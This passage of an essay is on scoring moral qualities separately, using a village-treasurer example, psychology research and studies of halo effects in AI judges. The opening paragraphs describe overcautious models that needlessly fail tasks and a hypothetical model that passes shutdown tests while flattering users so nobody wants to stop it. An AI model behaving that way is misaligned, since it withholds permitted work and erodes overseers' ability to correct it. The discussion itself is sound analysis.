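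Obedience to human control still doesn't measure how good a model is, because a model could accept every shutdown and give terrible medical advice. The draft also forbids helping with biological weapons and producing sexually explicit content, which would be unnecessary if control were all that mattered.

There is a good argument for putting control first even if it isn't the most important value. People who can stop and correct a system have a chance to fix its other faults, including those nobody thought to measure. Putting control first therefore helps supply a protection that the four-step argument assumes is missing. But models that fail tasks to stay within the rules will sometimes do so needlessly, just as some models refuse harmless questions.

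The rule could also become a proxy when Microsoft starts training on it. The company would need a way to score human control, perhaps by counting how often a model accepts shutdown in tests. A model could get a perfect score and still flatter its users so effectively that nobody wanted to shut it down. To find out whether people had control, Microsoft would also have to check whether they could tell when the model was wrong.

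The village could similarly require its treasurer to let any villager inspect the accounts at any time. Hugh and Ruth could both agree to that. The villagers wouldn't learn from it which of the two was the better person, but they would have a chance to discover a theft that Hugh had decided not to mention.

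## Ways of assessing moral qualities separately

Open accounts would protect the village's money, but the villagers would still have to choose a treasurer. To do better than counting quarrels, they need to score several qualities and have some assurance that the scores don't all reflect the same overall impression.

### Morality, sociability and competence

Psychologists have often sorted impressions of other people into two dimensions, warmth and competence. In 2007, Colin Leach, Naomi Ellemers and Manuela Barreto argued that warmth combines two different qualities, morality and sociability. Pagliaro, Ellemers and colleagues (2016), in *Once Dishonest, Always Dishonest?*, adapted scales from that work, using the words honest, sincere and trustworthy for morality; friendly, warm and kind for sociability; and competent, intelligent and skillful for competence.

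Landy and colleagues tested whether people distinguish the three when they judge someone they know. In one study, 507 people each rated six acquaintances, including someone they liked, someone they disliked and a parent, on 18 traits. A second study, with 414 people, added traits that belong to two dimensions, such as "disciplined". The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that could explain why some ratings rise and fall together. On their measure of misfit, where anything above 0.10 is poor, two dimensions scored 0.13 on average and three scored 0.08. A fourth lowered the score only to 0.07, so three seem to be enough.

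When the researchers forced the ratings into two dimensions, morality tended to merge with competence rather than sociability. In the first study, morality correlated at 0.53 with competence and 0.3 with sociability. The villagers therefore relied on the weaker of the two links when they inferred honesty from how well someone got along with others. However, some of the 0.53 correlation may be a halo effect, since people who disapprove of someone's morals also rate that person as less competent.

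The boundaries between these qualities are not always clear. Pagliaro and colleagues counted "kind" as a sociability word, while Landy and colleagues treated "compassionate" as partly moral and partly social. An evaluator who wants to score kindness should first decide whether it means a pleasant manner, which Hugh has, or help that requires some sacrifice from the helper.

Factor analysis of ratings also reflects how people judge, which may differ from how character is built. People see moral traits as especially strong signs of a person's true nature. In a study of 299 students by Pagliaro and colleagues, moral traits scored 7.18 out of 9 on this measure, compared with 5.51 for sociability and 5.29 for competence. A mistaken honesty score could therefore distort opinions of someone more than a mistaken friendliness score.

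### Several kinds of bad person

Morality probably needs dividing too. People may interpret different moral acts differently, but research on impressions often treats morality as one category, as *Separate and unequal* points out.

In the University of Oregon dissertation *Perceiving Different Types of Bad People*, Dimakis collected fifty characteristics of a bad person, such as selfishness, racism and a lack of empathy. Participants who sorted them into groups distinguished several types, including the psychopath, the abuser, the narcissist and the bigot. Dimakis then tested what people infer about someone who fits a type. They readily assumed that the person had other faults typical of that type, but were less ready to assume faults typical of a different type. A model that combined the types with a single scale from good to bad predicted these inferences best.

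A single score for morality would hide the difference between a bigot and a narcissist, which matters a lot to anyone who has to work with them. But thinking in types can also mislead people. Once the villagers have labeled Ruth a "troublemaker", they may assume she has every other fault they associate with troublemakers. The types are also categories in observers' minds, and Dimakis recommends repeating the research with more diverse groups, such as liberals and conservatives.

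The villagers could take their first list of qualities to score from *Forming Evaluations of Moral Character* (Landy and Perry, 2024). Across five studies with 720 participants in total, people gave the most importance to being honest, helpful, compassionate, loyal and responsible. These are the qualities people look for, and they may overlook others that matter. For example, courage isn't in the top five, but Ruth could hardly have accused the thief without it.

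### How observers combine what they know

Landy and Perry also studied how people combine several pieces of information. Their summary for general readers, *How do we decide if someone is a good or bad person?* (Cognitive Science Society), gives the example of Sam, a brutally honest colleague who says your new haircut looks terrible. People seem to judge Sam by roughly averaging everything relevant they know, so Sam's honesty counts in favor and the lack of compassion counts against.

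Averaging scores can reproduce the villagers' mistake even if nobody believes that harmony is the whole of goodness. Suppose they give Hugh 9 out of 10 for peaceableness and know nothing else about him, so his average is 9. They give Ruth 3 for peaceableness and 9 for honesty, so hers is 6. Hugh wins because they know less about him. If they discovered that he deserved a 2 for honesty, his average would drop to 5.5 and Ruth would lead. An evaluator who averages should therefore try to find out any missing scores.

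Landy and Adriazola (2026) proposed in *The what, how, and why of moral character judgments* that people give negative information more weight than positive, though they acknowledge that the research is limited. If a bad score counts double, Ruth's average falls to (3 + 3 + 9) / 3 = 5, and discovering her honesty helps her even less.

### Checking that two scores measure two things

A form with separate boxes for honesty and kindness doesn't guarantee separate judgements, because a judge who likes someone may give that person high marks for both. In 1959, Donald Campbell, who later formulated Campbell's law, and the psychologist Donald Fiske published a way to check for this, the multitrait-multimethod design. An evaluator measures at least two traits by at least two methods, which can be different judges, and compares the correlations.

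Suppose two villagers each rate a large number of neighbours for honesty and kindness, with these results:

| Ratings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One judge's honesty ratings and the same judge's kindness ratings | 0.7 |
| Two judges' honesty ratings | 0.3 |
| One judge's honesty ratings and the other judge's kindness ratings | 0.1 |

Discriminant validity is evidence that two scales measure different things rather than one general impression. These scales have poor discriminant validity. The judges do notice something specific to honesty, since 0.3 is higher than 0.1, but a judge's kindness ratings predict that judge's honesty ratings much better than another judge's honesty ratings do.

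A simple model gives an idea of what the ratings contain. Suppose each rating is the sum of the quality itself, the judge's private impression of the neighbour and random error. Set the total variance of a rating at 1, and assume that both qualities contribute equally and that the two judges' impressions are unrelated. Two judges can then agree about honesty only because of honesty itself, which must account for 0.3 of the variance. The correlation of 0.1 comes from a real link between honesty and kindness. One judge's ratings share that link and also the private impression, *g*, so

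0.1 + *g* = 0.7

and *g* = 0.6. The judge's general impression makes up 60% of the rating, honesty 30% and error 10%. The real correlation between honesty and kindness is 0.1 / 0.3, or about 0.33, less than half of what either judge's ratings suggest.

The model has two weaknesses. If both judges have heard the same gossip, they will agree because of it, and the model will count the gossip as honesty. A neighbour may also be honest with one judge and not with the other, and then their disagreement is partly accurate.

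Moral impressions seem to depend heavily on who is judging. *What is the moral person like?* (Pringle, Sun and Carlson, 2024) compared how people saw their own morality with how others saw it, in two samples totalling 458 people. General positivity strongly influenced the impressions, which were also largely particular to each judge. The part that people and their acquaintances agreed on was still informative, because those who scored higher on it were more respected and donated more in a laboratory game.

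### Keeping the scores apart

Those results suggest giving each quality its own judges. If one villager rates honesty and another rates kindness, neither villager's private impression can affect both scores. Using several judges for the same quality also helps, because their private impressions tend to cancel out. In the example, honesty accounts for 30% of the variance in one judge's rating, 68% in the average of five judges' ratings and 81% in the average of ten. Adding judges doesn't cancel out gossip they have all heard.

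Separate evidence for each quality offers some protection against that. One group could check how the candidates have handled other people's money, using records with the names removed. A second could speak to neighbours who have needed help, and a third to people who have disagreed with a candidate. The groups wouldn't see one another's notes until they had finished. The same event can bear on two qualities. Ruth's accusation is evidence of her honesty, but the people assessing harmony can still ask whether she listened to the man she accused and how she treated his brothers afterwards.

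A village with too few judges to divide the work can score one quality at a time. Each judge would rate every candidate for honesty and put the sheet away before starting on kindness. This encourages judges to assess Ruth's honesty against Hugh's rather than by their feelings about her. They should leave a box empty if they have no evidence, since a guess will probably come from their general impression of the candidate.

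All of this takes time, and in a small village it may be impossible to hide whose records are whose.

### Tests with AI judges

Researchers have tried some of these steps on a large scale with language models, which developers now use to grade other models' answers against lists of criteria.

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four AI judges compare answers to 500 difficult questions on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The correlations between most of these criteria were above 0.93, so five scores carried little more information than one. The scores explained only about 74% of the variation in overall verdicts for GPT-4o-mini, and about a tenth for one version of DeepSeek-R1-32B. Asking the judges for one criterion at a time changed the scores considerably but not the ranking of the models.

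Such high correlations don't prove a halo effect, since a better answer may be more correct, more complete and better written. A comparison with people rating the same work is more informative. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured halo in essay marking by using a statistical model to account for the quality of the essays and the harshness of the judge, then measuring the remaining correlation between the judge's scores for separate qualities.

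| Essay set | Median AI judge | Two trained human raters |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

When the AI judges and the humans rated the same essays, no AI judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human. Sunkavalli still considers the question open because the comparison planned in advance, which used different essays for the AI judges and the humans, had suggested the opposite. Sunkavalli added the same-essay comparison after seeing that result.

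In the same study, scoring each quality in a separate request roughly halved the halo among six cheaper AI judges, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict on one criterion can also change when other criteria appear beside it, or even when their order changes. The largest model tested, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict on about 89% of medical criteria whether it saw them alone or together. But most answers had many criteria, so only 36% of answers kept the same verdict on every criterion.

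Reducing the halo effect doesn't necessarily make judgments more accurate. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, compared 12 AI judges with human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Asking about each criterion in a separate request made little difference to average agreement with humans, and agreement fell for every judge that also had to explain its verdicts. One possible reason is that the criteria rarely conflicted. The human annotators preferred different answers on different criteria in only about 10% of the pairs. Judging qualities separately should matter more when choosing between people like Ruth and Hugh, whose strengths are so different.

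Separate scoring doesn't fix a judge who is too harsh, either. Sunkavalli's judges had similar correlations with human marks, but their average marks for the same essays differed by as much as 219 points out of 1,000. Having a judge repeat its marking made the marks more stable but not more accurate. Comparing its marks with human marks on 100 essays removed much of the overall bias, but many individual errors remained.

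Several AI judges are also not as good as several independent people, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that on graded criteria AI judges agreed with one another more than with human ratings. They compared three language models with Jev, a system that chooses among fixed answers without writing an explanation. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. Mikhailov and colleagues found that a majority vote among AI judges did no better than the best single judge.

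*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) suggests that testing a new questionnaire on AI-simulated people would mislead evaluators, because simulated respondents merged scales that real respondents' answers kept apart. A good questionnaire could then seem to lack discriminant validity. Newer models may not solve such problems on their own. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, cites research in which larger reasoning models were more prone to entangling criteria.

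### Too much of a virtue

Even separate scores can measure the wrong thing. *Lost in Translation*, a paper on how psychologists measure character, objects that many scales treat a virtue as a general tendency to behave in some way, so that more of the behaviour means more of the virtue. Researchers who use such scales then conclude that people can have too much virtue. This would make no sense to Aristotle, who held that virtue lies between too little and too much and consists in doing what each situation calls for.

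Suppose villagers have ten occasions to criticise a neighbour in public, and only one, the theft of the harvest money, calls for it. Ruth speaks up about the theft and lets the other nine pass. Hugh stays quiet every time. Agnes criticises somebody on all ten.

| Villager | Times spoke up | Right decisions out of 10 | Right about the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 10 | Yes |
| Hugh | 0 | 9 | No |
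| Agnes | 10 | 1 | Yes |

A scale that counted how often people speak up would rank Agnes as by far the bravest. Counting right decisions puts Ruth first and Hugh a close second, because the theft counts no more than a squabble about a hedge. A sensible score would also reflect how much each occasion mattered. To assess that, judges need some practical wisdom of their own, and those who disagree about what a situation called for will disagree about the score.

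Most people don't seem to share Aristotle's worry about excess. Landy and Perry found that the more often someone displayed a moral trait, the better participants thought of them, even at extreme levels. But perhaps participants took "honest" to mean honest in the right way, and would have thought less of Agnes if they had watched her at work.

### Ana, Ben and Cai

Suppose the villagers solve all these problems and have accurate scores out of 10 for three new candidates.

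| Candidate | Honesty | Kindness | Harmony | Sum | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 7 | 3 | 19 | 3 |
| Ben | 3 | 6 | 10 | 19 | 3 |
| Cai | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 |

If they look only at harmony, Ben wins. If they add up the scores, Ana and Ben tie. If they choose the candidate whose lowest score is highest, Cai wins, and if they put honesty first, Ana wins. The scores are the same each time, so the results differ only because the rule changes.

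Adding weights doesn't settle the matter, because a little extra weight on honesty puts Ana first and a little extra on harmony puts Ben first. No set of weights puts Cai first, since he beats Ben only if honesty has at least a third more weight than harmony, and he beats Ana only if harmony has more weight than honesty. The villagers can prefer Cai only if they think that strengths elsewhere can't always make up for a serious weakness. Observers who weigh negative information more heavily may reason in a similar way. If every score below 5 counts double, Ana and Ben both average 5.5 and Cai averages 6.

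Poor discriminant validity can change the result without anyone noticing. If the villagers add a fourth scale for agreeableness, but it measures harmony again, the totals become 22 for Ana, 29 for Ben and 24 for Cai. Ben wins easily because the villagers have counted harmony, his best quality, twice.

Combining the scores also brings back the original problem, since candidates now have one number to raise. Under the sum, a candidate who expects to gain 2 points for honesty and lose 3 for harmony by reporting a theft will keep quiet. The lowest-score rule can also reward silence. Ana's lowest score is for harmony, and if she stopped reporting thefts and her scores for both honesty and harmony became 6, her lowest score would double. If candidates were ranked by honesty first, kindness would help a candidate only in a tie.

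### Leaving the scores uncombined

The villagers could instead keep the three scores separate. They could still rule out anyone who is no better than a rival on any quality and worse on at least one. A fourth candidate with scores of 5, 6 and 5 would lose to Cai, however the villagers weighed honesty against harmony.

The more qualities the villagers assess separately, the less often they can say that one person is simply better than another. If two people's scores on *k* qualities are independent and never tie, the probability that one person is better on all of them is 2 × (1/2)ᵏ, which is 25% for three qualities and about 0.2% for ten.

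The lack of a complete ranking may be accurate. Ana might be the best treasurer and Ben the best person to settle a boundary dispute, and a single total score would hide that difference. The villagers also don't need a complete ranking to recognise harm. Neth's condition of Actual Balance can hold even if nobody can rank some pairs of states.

But the village can have only one treasurer, so somebody has to weigh the scores against each other. If the villagers do this privately, they may give harmony all the weight even though they scored three qualities. Similarly, the AI judges scored conciseness but largely ignored those scores in their verdicts. One compromise is to set a minimum standard for the post, such as 5 for honesty, which would leave Ana and Cai. The villagers would then discuss the two in public and give reasons for their choice. Candidates could still aim for exactly 5, but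 the minimum wouldn't encourage them to let their honesty fall any lower.

### When candidates know the rules

Once candidates know what the villagers are measuring, even accurate scores can start to mislead, and the remedies for that are only partial.

Measuring more qualities helps even if the list is incomplete. Suppose that honesty, kindness and harmony are equally valuable, that none can fall below 0, and that they compete for resources as in Neth's example, so that their amounts x, y and z must keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ + 2ᶻ at most 24. The best state has 3 units of each, for a total value of 9.

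| Qualities rewarded | Final amounts | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Harmony | 4.46, 0, 0 | 4.46 |
| Harmony and honesty | 3.52, 3.52, 0 | 7.05 |
| All three | 3, 3, 3 | 9 |

Adding honesty to the rule recovers more than half of the lost value, although kindness, which the rule still omits, falls to zero.

The villagers could also change what they measure, looking at quarrels one year and at the handling of money the next, so that nobody could prepare for only one test. But it is hard to hold the other qualities constant in the meantime, as Neth points out, and honesty might decline in a year when nobody checked it.

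Neth finds early stopping plausible for public policy but raises two further difficulties. The damage may take time to appear. If the village audits its fund every three years, villagers could reward silence in three elections before anyone finds money missing. They may also misread the cause of a change in the fund. If it shrank because of a bad harvest, they could abandon a rule that was doing some good, and after a run of good harvests they could keep one that was doing harm.

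A check that candidates can't influence would help with both problems. The villagers could weigh a few of the miller's sacks without warning each month and compare the results with the number of complaints. If complaints dropped because the miller had become honest, the sacks would be full. If the sacks were still light, the villagers would know within weeks that people had stopped reporting him, and a bad harvest couldn't explain the missing weight.
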